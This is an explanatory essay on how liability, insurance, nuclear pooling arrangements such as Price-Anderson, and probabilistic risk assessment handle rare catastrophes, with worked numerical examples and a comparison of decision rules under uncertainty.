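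Whether making parents and lenders liable leads a firm to take more care depends on whether they can observe what the firm does. A bank that can't observe the firm will charge it more interest to cover the risk. The firm then has less of its own money to lose, so it may take even less care. Shavell describes the same effect with insurance. Someone with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium has only $170,000 left at stake. Parents can also respond by keeping less capital where courts can reach it. Economists who have studied these effects often conclude that lenders and parents should be liable for only part of the harm.

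Most countries would also have to change their laws, because courts normally treat a parent company and its subsidiary as separate and make the parent pay only in unusual cases.

### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

Punitive damages are payments beyond the victim's loss. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell set out the standard economic theory in 1998. If an injurer pays for only one in four of the harms it causes, the court should multiply damages by four when it does hold the injurer liable, so that the expected payment equals the expected harm.

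Multiplying damages for the catastrophe itself wouldn't help, because the firm can't pay even the basic sum. But a court could add the missing amount to smaller accidents with the same causes. Suppose the $10 billion firm also has a 10% yearly chance of a lesser accident that does $50 million of harm. The expected harm from the catastrophe that the firm would never pay for is $990 million a year:

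$990 million ÷ 10% = $9.9 billion of punitive damages per lesser accident

The firm can just afford this on top of the $50 million. If the precaution halves both risks, it now saves the firm about $500 million a year, so the firm buys it. Weil has proposed a version of this for AI.

The method fails if lesser accidents are too rare. If the chance of one is 1% a year, the court would have to add $99 billion to the award, and the firm could pay only a tenth of that. The precaution would then save the firm about $55 million a year, which is less than the precaution costs. In this example, lesser accidents have to be about 19 times as common as the catastrophe before the firm takes the precaution. The award would also nearly bankrupt the firm, leaving it with almost nothing to lose afterwards.

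Courts would also need a credible estimate of the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and evidence that the lesser accident had the same causes. Otherwise firms would spend heavily on preventing small accidents without making the large one less likely, or try to hide the small ones. American courts also usually award punitive damages only for reckless or malicious behaviour, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the actual damages would be constitutional. The award in the example is nearly 200 times the actual damages.

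### Choosing between liability and regulation

The alternative to liability is regulation that requires the precaution in advance. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) compares the two on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. The comparison gives somewhat different results for a reactor accident and a laboratory leak.

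Liability works best when the company knows far more than a regulator could. Reactor operators know their own plants, but reactors come in few designs, and a regulator can employ nuclear engineers and collect data from every plant. Laboratory work is more varied, and scientists may understand a new experiment much better than any inspector. Inspectors can still check air filters, training and waste treatment, which are similar across laboratories.

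Reactors and laboratories could both cause more damage than their owners could pay for, which favours regulation over liability. Shavell gives the example of a utility with $100 million in assets whose reactor could do billions of dollars of damage. A laboratory with $10 billion in assets could pay for an even smaller share of the damage from a pandemic, less than a thousandth of the $16 trillion that Cutler and Summers estimated for COVID-19.

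A reactor operator and a laboratory differ most in their chance of escaping a lawsuit. Everyone would know which reactor had melted down, although individual cancer patients would struggle to prove that it made them ill. After a leak, the laboratory could argue that the virus came from an animal, and most of the victims would live abroad.

The best argument for liability is that it saves administrative costs. The liability system spends money only when an accident happens, while regulators have to inspect every site whether or not anything goes wrong. Shavell (2012) shows that this makes the negligence rule cheaper to enforce. Lawsuits are still expensive, and Shavell cites estimates that the system spends a dollar or more for each dollar a victim receives. For reactors, the saving from avoiding inspections is small compared with the possible harm, because there are few reactors to inspect.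 There are far more laboratories, so it makes sense to inspect closely only those that handle pathogens able to start a pandemic.

On these four points both hazards need safety rules, and laboratories need them more, because a laboratory could more easily avoid both being sued and paying damages. But a company that follows the rules pays nothing for the risk that remains, so it may still do too much of the activity, as under negligence liability. A regulator can also set the wrong rule. In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, neither liability nor regulation leads to the right level of care by itself, and using both is generally better. For a laboratory, rules could set a minimum standard of containment, while liability for small leaks would give it a reason to exceed that standard, because it can afford to pay for such leaks and investigators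 can trace them.

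## Insurance, pooled liability and the nuclear precedent

Compulsory insurance against a catastrophe can cost many times the expected loss, because the insurer has to keep enough money available to pay if the catastrophe happens. The American nuclear industry has dealt with this problem since 1957, mostly by requiring reactor owners to promise to pay for each other's accidents.

### What makes a risk insurable

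Insurers look for large numbers of independent, measurable losses. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses in different towns for $100,000 each, and each house has a 1% chance of burning down in a given year. The insurer expects 100 fires and $10 million of claims. The chance of more than 140 fires in a year is less than 1 in 10,000, so the insurer is very safe if it holds another $4 million in reserve.

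Now suppose all 10,000 houses stand below one dam that has a 1% chance of failing each year. Expected annual claims are still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in the year the dam fails. To cover that loss, it needs almost $1 billion available every year.

That reserve is the insurer's capital, and the investors who provide it want a reward for the risk of losing it. If they want 5 percentage points a year more than safe bonds pay, the premiums look roughly like this, before staff costs and tax:

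| Risk | Expected loss | Extra capital | Cost of capital | Premium | Premium ÷ expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate fires, 1% each | $10 million | $4 million | $0.2 million | $10.2 million | 1.02 |
| One dam, 1% | $10 million | $990 million | $49.5 million | $59.5 million | 6 |
| One dam, 0.1% | $1 million | $999 million | $50 million | $51 million | 51 |

The multiple grows as the disaster becomes rarer, because the capital has to match the size of the loss whatever its probability.

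An insurer could avoid this cost by not holding the capital. European rules, for example, require insurers to hold only enough to survive all but the worst year in 200. If the 0.1% dam were an insurer's only large risk, that standard would require almost no capital for it. The insurer could charge little more than $1 million a year and go bankrupt if the dam failed, so cheap cover for a very rare catastrophe may be worthless.

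The probability of a catastrophe is also hard to estimate. Fire insurers have long records of claims, but the dam's 1% is an engineer's estimate. If the true figure is 3%, expected claims triple. Insurers either charge more to allow for such mistakes or refuse to sell the cover.

### Reinsurance, catastrophe bonds and government backstops

Reinsurance is insurance for insurers, and it reduces the capital they need. A reinsurer that covers ten such dams in different countries faces ten independent risks, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 billion. Three or more dams would fail in the same year only about once in 9,000 years, so $2 billion of capital is enough for all ten. The premium for each dam falls from about $60 million to about $20 million, which is still twice the expected loss.

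Pooling works for floods and earthquakes in different places, but not for a pandemic that reaches every country at once. Size is another limit. Reinsurers worldwide have less than $1 trillion of capital, so they couldn't pay for a $1 trillion disaster even if they covered nothing else.

Catastrophe bonds, such as the World Bank's pandemic bonds, bring in money from other investors, who earn extra interest but may lose what they put in. A separate company holds the money in safe securities, so the insurer doesn't depend on the investors being able to pay after a disaster. A pension fund may also accept a smaller reward than an insurer's shareholders would, since hurricanes have little to do with share prices. If investors wanted only 2 percentage points above the expected loss, the 1% dam's cover would cost $30 million a year.

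Some catastrophe bonds pay according to the insurer's actual claims, which take time to settle. Others pay more quickly, when a measurement such as wind speed passes a set level, but the measurement may not match the damage, as critics said of the pandemic bonds. A disaster that also crashed the stock market would remove much of the bonds' appeal, because investors would lose money on their bonds and stocks at the same time.

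A government backstop is a promise to cover losses above what private insurers or firms will bear. The government doesn't need to hold the money in advance, because it can borrow after the disaster and repay over decades. But if it charges nothing for the promise, it creates moral hazard, which is the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss.

The United States created a backstop for terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, puts insurers' losses from the attacks at $32.5 billion. Insurers then limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it, and major building projects stalled because banks often lend only to insured borrowers. Under a 2002 law, insurers have to offer terrorism cover and the Treasury shares large losses. On the terms Congress set in 2019, an insurer first pays claims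 equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums, and the Treasury then pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $1 billion of claims would therefore pay:

$200 million + 20% × $800 million = $360 million

The Treasury would pay the other $640 million. The programme applies only once the industry's total losses pass $200 million, and it stops at $100 billion a year. The Treasury charges no premium in advance, but it can recover some of its costs later through a surcharge on policyholders.

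The programme made cover available again, but it probably does little to prevent attacks. The owner of an office tower can hire guards, but can't find out what terrorists are planning, and attackers can choose a less protected building.

### The Price-Anderson system

In the 1950s utilities and reactor manufacturers would not build nuclear plants without a limit on their liability for accidents. Congress set one in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it expected to need for about ten years. It has since extended the act five times, most recently in 2024. The latest extension mainly moved the expiry date from the end of 2025 to the end of 2065 (Morgan Lewis, *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework*, 2024). Congress also raised the cover for Department of Energy contractors' accidents abroad from $500 million to $2 billion.

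For a large commercial reactor, the layers are as follows, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025):

| Layer | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual cover | Private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 covered reactors | Up to $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more, or about $0.75 billion |
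| Damage above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount or source |

A pool of private insurance companies called American Nuclear Insurers sells the first layer of coverage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives an average premium of about $1.5 million per site in 2025. American Nuclear Insurers explains that the limit applies over the lifetime of the policy, so an early accident would leave less coverage for a later one.

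The second layer avoids most of the cost of capital, because owners set no money aside and pay only after an accident. They pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take about seven years. At a 5% cost of capital, holding $15 billion in advance would cost the industry $750 million a year, or almost $8 million per reactor. But owners might be short of money just when they had to pay, for instance if regulators shut down similar reactors after a serious accident.

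After a severe release of radiation, owners must give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. Other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. If claims looked likely to exceed 15% of the available money, a federal court would have to approve a plan for sharing it out. Above the cap, the act commits Congress to consider further relief but doesn't say where the money would come from. After a $50 billion accident, victims would depend on Congress for about two-thirds of their compensation.

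No accident has reached the second layer. The largest test was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return any unspent money, which some did. The insurance pools eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

The rules are looser for small reactors. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors counts as one reactor in the second layer, so its owner would owe up to $165.9 million after an accident elsewhere, instead of $995.6 million. Owners of reactors below 100 megawatts don't contribute to that layer. Total liability for an accident at one of these smaller reactors is capped at $560 million, and the federal government pays for any damage above the reactor's insurance, up to that cap.

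The act also hasn't reassured every investor. Japanese lenders have held up a $40 billion project to build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama because they fear liability for an accident, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026). American officials told the lenders they would owe nothing, but hadn't put this in a binding document.

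### Unlimited liability and Fukushima

Japanese law makes nuclear operators strictly liable for accidents and sets no cap on what they owe. It also requires ¥120 billion ($800 million at ¥150 to the dollar) of insurance or similar security for each plant.

By March 2026, Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco), the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, had paid ¥11.7 trillion in compensation for the plant's 2011 meltdowns. It expects the total to reach ¥13.8 trillion, about $92 billion, according to a Board of Audit report described in 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). That total is about 115 times the required security. Decommissioning the plant will cost at least another ¥5.8 trillion.

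Even after the Fukushima accident, the loss was hard to measure. Japan's government estimated the total cost at ¥11 trillion in 2013 and ¥21.5 trillion in 2016, according to Reuters' *Japan doubles Fukushima disaster-related cost to 21.5 trillion yen* (2016).

Tepco couldn't pay such sums, so the government supported it through a public fund, backed by up to ¥15.4 trillion of special bonds. All Japanese nuclear operators now pay the fund a total of ¥194.6 billion a year, and Tepco pays an extra levy when it can afford to. It paid no extra levy for the 2022 financial year, when high fuel prices caused a loss. The fund also plans to sell its Tepco shares.

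If the shares eventually sell for ¥1,500 each and Tepco's extra levy rises as planned, the government will recover its money by the 2050 financial year. If they sell at the 2025 average price of about ¥615 and the levy stays the same, recovery will take until 2065. The auditors calculate that Tepco's own payments would cover between 29% and 43% of the ¥15.4 trillion. The rest would come mainly from other operators, public money and the share sale. Taxpayers also pay the interest, which the auditors leave out of these calculations. It would be about ¥100 billion a year at March 2026 rates.

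Unlimited liability therefore made Tepco responsible for the whole bill but can't force the company to pay more than part of it. It also didn't guarantee quick compensation. The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026) reports that 176 evacuees settled only in August 2026, more than 15 years after the accident. They dropped their claims against the government, which Japan's Supreme Court had found not liable in 2022.

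The threat of unlimited damages also didn't lead Tepco to take enough care. In 2008 an internal study estimated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, but Tepco didn't raise its defences before 2011. One accident can't show how much difference a liability cap makes, but Tepco had little more reason to fear a $90 billion bill than one just large enough to bankrupt it.

The American system would limit liability for an accident at three reactors on one site to $47.8 billion, because the second and third layers would apply to each reactor. That is about half of Fukushima's expected compensation. For an accident as costly as Fukushima, American victims would have a clearer claim on other reactor owners, but would depend on Congress for the other half.

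### How large the subsidy is

The cap saves reactor owners the cost of insuring against larger accidents. Industry representatives have denied that this is a subsidy, and one defender argued that it would become one only if an accident exceeded the cap. The economist Anthony Heyes, writing in Regulation (2002), replied that if the government paid for his car insurance, he would benefit whether or not he crashed. That is right, but the size of the benefit is much harder to establish:

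| Estimate | Value per reactor per year | Method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dubin and Rothwell, 1990 | Up to $33 million in 2001 dollars | Extrapolation from insurance premiums |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, 1998 | About a tenth of that | The same method, with a correction |
| Congressional Budget Office, 2008 | About $600,000 | Models of accidents and their damage |

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy To Nuclear Power Through Price‐Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated the subsidy by extrapolating from the premiums owners paid for compulsory insurance to damage above the liability cap. Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance arrangements. Heyes later called both estimates unreliable because the method assumes that insurers know the true risk and reveal it in their prices, whereas Heyes argued that insurers are as ignorant of it as everyone else.

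The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* (2008) relied on government studies of how often reactors might release radiation and what harm would follow. It concluded that the subsidy was worth less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant. If the models understated the expected loss tenfold, a fair premium would still add only about 1% to that cost. This estimate depends on the models, which may miss accidents that their designers didn't think of.

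The methods also measure different things, since a fair premium equals the expected loss and a private premium also includes the cost of capital. If insurers had to hold $100 billion against an American nuclear accident, capital costing 5% a year would add $5 billion to annual premiums, or about $53 million per reactor, even if an accident were almost impossible. The expected loss is the better guide to whether nuclear power covers the harm it may cause, but the private premium is more useful for predicting whether anyone would build reactors without the cap.

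Supporters of the act value its guaranteed source of compensation, which an ordinary lawsuit against a bankrupt utility wouldn't provide. Heyes accepted that protecting a new industry had made sense in the 1950s but thought the argument no longer applied. He also worried about moral hazard, although he noted that an owner who loses a reactor loses a great deal of money even when liability is capped, and that inspectors limit how far owners can neglect safety.

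### Mutual insurance and inspections by other operators

The second layer gives every owner a financial interest in everyone else's safety. Suppose each of the 95 reactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident large enough to use up that layer. Each reactor's expected payment is then:

95 × 1/10,000 × $165.9 million = about $1.6 million a year

Only about $17,000 of this comes from the reactor's own risk, and the rest comes from the other 94 reactors. Sharing the bill gives owners a reason to watch each other, but it hardly rewards them for improving their own plants, because a careful owner pays the same share as a careless one.

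Cleaning up the Three Mile Island plant after its accident cost about $1 billion, far more than the damage to the public, and the owner had only $300 million of property insurance. The accident also turned public opinion against other nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded by requiring insurance for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged plant, and the minimum is now $1.06 billion per site. The only company that sells this cover is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which utilities formed in 1980 as a mutual insurer, owned by the firms it insures.

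In 1979 the utilities also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to inspect plants. Many of the inspectors work at other plants, so they know the equipment and where problems tend to go unnoticed. INPO grades each plant, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. NEIL uses the grades when it sets premiums, so poor safety costs the owner money long before an accident. NEIL insures the owners' property rather than the public, but most failures that could release radiation would also wreck the plant.

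Mutual ownership may also increase the amount of cover available. The Union of Concerned Scientists has pointed out that reactor owners can buy far more cover for their own plants than the industry says is available for damage to the public.

American reactors have become much safer since then. Trout reports that critical safety incidents have fallen more than tenfold while output per plant has risen, and gives insurers much of the credit, but doesn't show how much of the improvement they caused. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and electricity markets changed. The economist Catherine Hausman (2014) found that safety didn't worsen when independent power companies bought about half of the country's reactors, and improved on some measures. The inspections plausibly helped too, but nobody has measured by how much. Every plant belongs to INPO,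 so researchers have no uninspected plants for comparison.

Trout also argues that insurers judged the risk well from the start. In the 1970s they estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which Trout considers about right, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. Whether the insurers' figure fits the record depends on what counts as serious and on the period. By 1979, American reactors had had one such accident, Three Mile Island, in a few hundred reactor-years. They have now had one in more than 4,000, a rate closer to the government's estimate. Safety improvements may explain the change, but the record doesn't clearly show that the insurers were better forecasters.

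### Whether insurers act as private regulators

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers often do a regulator's work. An insurer has to estimate risks and decide which precautions are worth requiring. It can then refuse to cover a careless firm, charge it more, inspect it, or make it pay the first part of any loss. Insurers have also paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter rules. American car insurers, for example, funded crash ratings and campaigned for compulsory airbags.

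In 2022 Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued that such successes are limited. In Trout's summary of the sceptics' evidence, insurers often fail to control moral hazard or cooperate with each other. Some charge too little to win customers, and some help policyholders avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. An insurer that wants to reduce its claims can hire better lawyers instead of preventing accidents.

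Both sides agree that insurance sometimes reduces harm. Trout's 2025 framework is meant to predict when it will. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would benefit from more demand for AI insurance, although other organisations funded the research.

The first step in the framework is to estimate how far the firm's safety falls short without insurance. Suppose the right level of safety spending is $100 million a year, and an uninsured firm spends $40 million because it could never pay for the worst accident. Moral hazard from insurance might cut this to $20 million. If the insurer's requirements then add $50 million, the firm spends $70 million, and the public is safer than before. If the uninsured firm had already been spending $95 million, the insurer would have had a gap of only $5 million to close.

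Trout expects the largest gaps where accidents are rare, cost more than $100 million and hurt people who aren't the firm's customers. People who live near a reactor can't influence its operator the way customers can, by refusing to buy a dangerous product. The gap also widens when competitors can copy a firm's safety research.

The second question is whether the insurer can and will close the gap, which depends on the risk, the policyholder, the insurer and the structure of the market. Trout favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. An insurer that covers the whole industry benefits from any safety research it funds, whereas one of many competitors would share the benefits with its rivals. Trout is more sceptical of a captive, an insurer owned by the one company it insures, because it can't easily overrule its owner. Trout's proposal for AI developers builds on this distinction.

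The framework explains the nuclear system well, but that system partly inspired it. Better evidence comes from oil and gas drilling in Texas, where the economist Judson Boomhower (2019) studied a rule that made it harder for firms to escape environmental costs through bankruptcy. Small firms' environmental record improved substantially, and much of their production moved to larger firms with better records. The study supports Trout's first step, that insurance requirements help most when firms can't pay. It is weaker evidence about inspections, because some of the benefit came from driving risky firms out of the industry.

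Under this framework, insurers can do little about terrorism, since most of the risk comes from people they don't insure. Trout writes that "insurers will never replace the police" and limits the theory to accidents.

Cyber insurance has a mixed record. For years, insurers relied on long annual questionnaires, which told them little about a company whose defences and attackers kept changing. After a breach, some insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. This reduced the insurer's legal risk but made the next breach harder to prevent.

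Insurers have since improved, and many now scan their customers' systems continuously and insist on basic protections such as a second login step. Trout notes that cyber insurance is profitable even though many premiums depend mainly on a company's size and industry. But this profit is weak evidence that the insurance prevents losses. Premiums that don't depend on a company's defences don't reward it for improving them, although charging a larger business more may still discourage it from taking on more risk.

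The largest cyberattacks also resemble the dam more than the house fires. NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, caused about $10 billion of damage. Some insurers refused to pay, arguing that it was an act of war, but American courts ruled against them in a case brought by the drug company Merck. In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London began requiring its cyber policies to exclude the most damaging attacks by governments. Insurers are willing to help prevent ordinary breaches, but they have left much of the catastrophic risk with their customers.

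## Safety rules set before any harm occurs

Because a safety rule applies before an accident, it can protect the public even from a company that could never pay damages. Deciding how strict to make the rule is difficult, however. A transport ministry can set speed limits by counting crashes, but a regulator licensing a new type of reactor has no accidents of that type to count. Nuclear engineers instead estimate the risk by breaking the accident into smaller failures, many of which have happened, and calculating how often they would occur together.

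### Calculating the odds of an accident nobody has seen

In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each safety barrier would fail, and work out the harm each resulting sequence of events would cause.

Suppose a reactor loses power from the grid once every 20 years on average. Two diesel generators should then run the cooling pumps. Each fails to start 2% of the time, so if the failures are independent, both fail 0.04% of the time. The crew then has a 25% chance of not restoring power before the fuel overheats, which damages the reactor core. If that happens, the containment building has a 10% chance of letting radiation escape. An event tree follows every branch:

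| Generators | Power back in time? | Containment | Chance per year | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one starts | – | – | 1 in 20 | None |
| Both fail | Yes | – | 1 in 67,000 | None |
| Both fail | No | Holds | 1 in 222,000 | $2 billion |
| Both fail | No | Fails | 1 in 2 million | $100 billion |

The chance of core damage is the sum of the probabilities in the last two rows, or 1 in 200,000 a year. The expected loss is about $59,000 a year, and $50,000 of that comes from the least likely outcome.

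A real study adds up thousands of such paths. Maintenance records supply failure rates for pumps and generators, but the figures for human error rest partly on judgement.

The weakest step is usually the assumption that failures are independent. If 5% of generator failures have a cause that also stops the other generator, such as contaminated fuel, the chance of losing both rises from 0.04% to about 0.14%. Leaving out a starting event can cause an even larger error. Suppose a flood that comes once in 1,000 years would cut the grid connection and disable both generators, and the crew would fail to restore power half the time. The flood alone would create a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of core damage, 100 times the total for the original tree.

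### Nuclear safety goals and the British test

A regulator also has to decide what probability is low enough. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of dying from cancer, and a similar goal for immediate deaths in accidents. Kadak (2008), in lecture notes for nuclear engineers at MIT, puts the existing cancer risk at about 200 in 100,000 a year, so the goal allows a plant to add about 2 in a million a year.

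Checking this directly requires a model of winds, evacuation and radiation doses. Staff guidance that the NRC (1997) considered therefore sets two targets for earlier stages of an accident. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release of radiation less than once in 100,000. The reactor in the example meets both targets until the analyst includes the flood. If all 95 large US reactors just met the core-damage target, one of them would suffer core damage about once a century.

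The NRC has insisted that these are goals, not limits. In earlier instructions to its staff, it said the uncertainties were too large for calculated risks to serve as licensing requirements. A plant must also satisfy detailed engineering rules, whatever its calculated risk.

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under a 1949 court ruling about a coal mine, an employer can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as normally intolerable for the public, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the employer must keep looking for reasonable improvements.

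Suppose a second water supply at a nuclear plant would cost £4 million and save one life on average, valued at £2 million. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. British nuclear inspectors, however, have required safety measures that cost up to about 2 times their benefit when risks to the public are low, and up to 10 times when they are high. At a factor of 3, the limit would be £6 million, so the plant would have to buy the water supply. The British test is meant to require more safety than Parson's marginal rule. The extra spending gives some protection against underestimated risks, but it can also take money from cheaper ways of saving lives.

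### What the accident record showed

In 1975 the US government published the first full probabilistic study of reactors, which estimated one core-damage accident in 20,000 reactor-years. Reviewers led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the method was sound but that the study greatly understated its uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island. The study looked better after the accident, because it had identified small leaks and operator errors as important dangers, and both had contributed.

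At Chernobyl in 1986, operators had switched off safety systems for a test. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami disabled backup power at several reactors at once, much like the flood in the example.

Power reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with three major core-damage accidents that wrecked five reactors. That is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, or one wrecked core per 4,000. The record looks worse than the American target of 1 in 10,000, but three accidents are too few to prove that the true rate is. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least three accidents in that time would be about one in three. At 1 in 100,000, the kind of figure many plants' own studies produce, it would be only about 1 in 900. So the low calculated figures can't have been right for the whole historical fleet, although modern reactors may be much safer than older ones.

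In March 2026 the NRC finished Part 53, its new reactor licensing rules, more than a year before the legal deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). Earlier rules assumed reactors cooled by ordinary water, so other designs needed many exemptions. Part 53 covers any type of reactor and lets designers use risk analyses to determine their safety and security requirements. NRC officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and application costs to fall by as much as half, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Companies can still use the older licensing routes (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026).

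In 2025, President Trump ordered what Campbell calls a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations in *Navigating Nuclear*, and Part 53 is one part of it. More flexible rules make sense for designs that need fewer pumps and generators, but they also give the risk analysis more influence over the design, so a mistake in the analysis matters more.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

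P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw alone adds a risk of 1 in a million, which makes the total about 1,000 times the report's figure. A lower figure in the report would barely change that total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist at CERN spoke of a collider risk below 1 in 10^40. Under the same assumptions about flaws, the total risk would still be about 1 in a million.

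For the example reactor, the correction is smaller but still important. If there is a 1% chance that the analysts missed something like the flood, and the true yearly risk in that case is 1 in 1,000, the estimated yearly chance of core damage rises from 1 in 200,000 to about 1 in 67,000.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in top journals. The CERN team's argument about the Brookhaven collider had around 30 steps. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake.

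The probability of catastrophe if the argument fails, P(X | not A), is much harder to defend, and Ord and colleagues admit that they have little idea what it should be. Most mistakes in a safety argument don't mean that the experiment is deadly, as their own best example shows. The Brookhaven safety case relied on the survival of the Moon and other bodies. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that this evidence was weaker than it seemed, because people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. When they corrected for this, they put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year, lower than CERN's original limit of 1 in 500 million.

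In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, a flawed prediction hid a danger. The bomb's designers had neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid acts such as dropping a pencil, even though any action could conceivably end the world. With no plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. A second safety argument that doesn't rely on the first is a better remedy than banning everything. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. This calculation doesn't apply to two reactor studies that copy the same flood map, because an error in the map would affect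 both.

### Five ways to decide when the odds are poorly known

Suppose a company has engineered a soil microbe that replaces much of the world's fertiliser. It is worth $5 billion a year, but it might spread out of control and ruin harvests at a cost of $1 trillion. Experts put the yearly chance of that somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 2,000 as the best guess. Safeguards would cost $1 billion a year and remove 80% of the risk. The expected yearly values, in billions of dollars compared with a ban, are:

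| Chance of disaster without safeguards | Allow freely | Require safeguards | Ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | +4.99 | +4.00 | 0 |
| 1 in 2,000 | +4.5 | +3.9 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | −5 | +2 | 0 |

The common decision rules give different answers:

| Decision rule | Choice | When the choice would change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value | Allow freely | If the best guess rose above 1 in 800 |
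| Strong precautionary principle | Ban | If the company proved the microbe safe |
| Least bad worst case | Ban | If the disaster became impossible |
| Sunstein's catastrophic harm principle | Safeguards | If the extra cost seemed too high for the protection |
| Break-even analysis | No ban, but safeguards undecided | If the range of estimates narrowed or moved |

**Expected value** uses the best guess regardless of the width of the range around it, so it is sensitive to the model error that Ord and colleagues describe. If there is a 10% chance that the best guess is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100, the combined probability is about 1 in 690, and safeguards become the best choice under this rule too.

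**The precautionary principle** has many versions. The strong one puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. Supporters point to asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of harm until it was too late to prevent severe damage (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Precautionary Principles*). Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version forbids "inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between", because every choice carries some risk. Banning the microbe means continuing to use fertiliser, which pollutes rivers and may have other dangers. A weaker version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, says only that scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious harm. This version avoids the contradiction but doesn't specify how much to spend on preventing harm from the microbe.

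**Choosing the least bad worst case**, which economists call maximin, oddly gives no credit for safeguards here, because a disaster is still possible with them and they cost an extra $1 billion. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends the rule only under three conditions from John Rawls: nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, people care little about gains from taking the risk, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. The microbe case doesn't meet the condition about gains, since $5 billion a year matters.

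Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, rejects the common complaint that maximin assumes infinite fear of risk, because someone who can't assign probabilities can't be ignoring low ones. But he thinks regulators should consider what they would lose by following maximin. In one of his examples, a new technology would yield $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. Maximin would ban it, which makes little sense if society can easily afford to lose $10 million.

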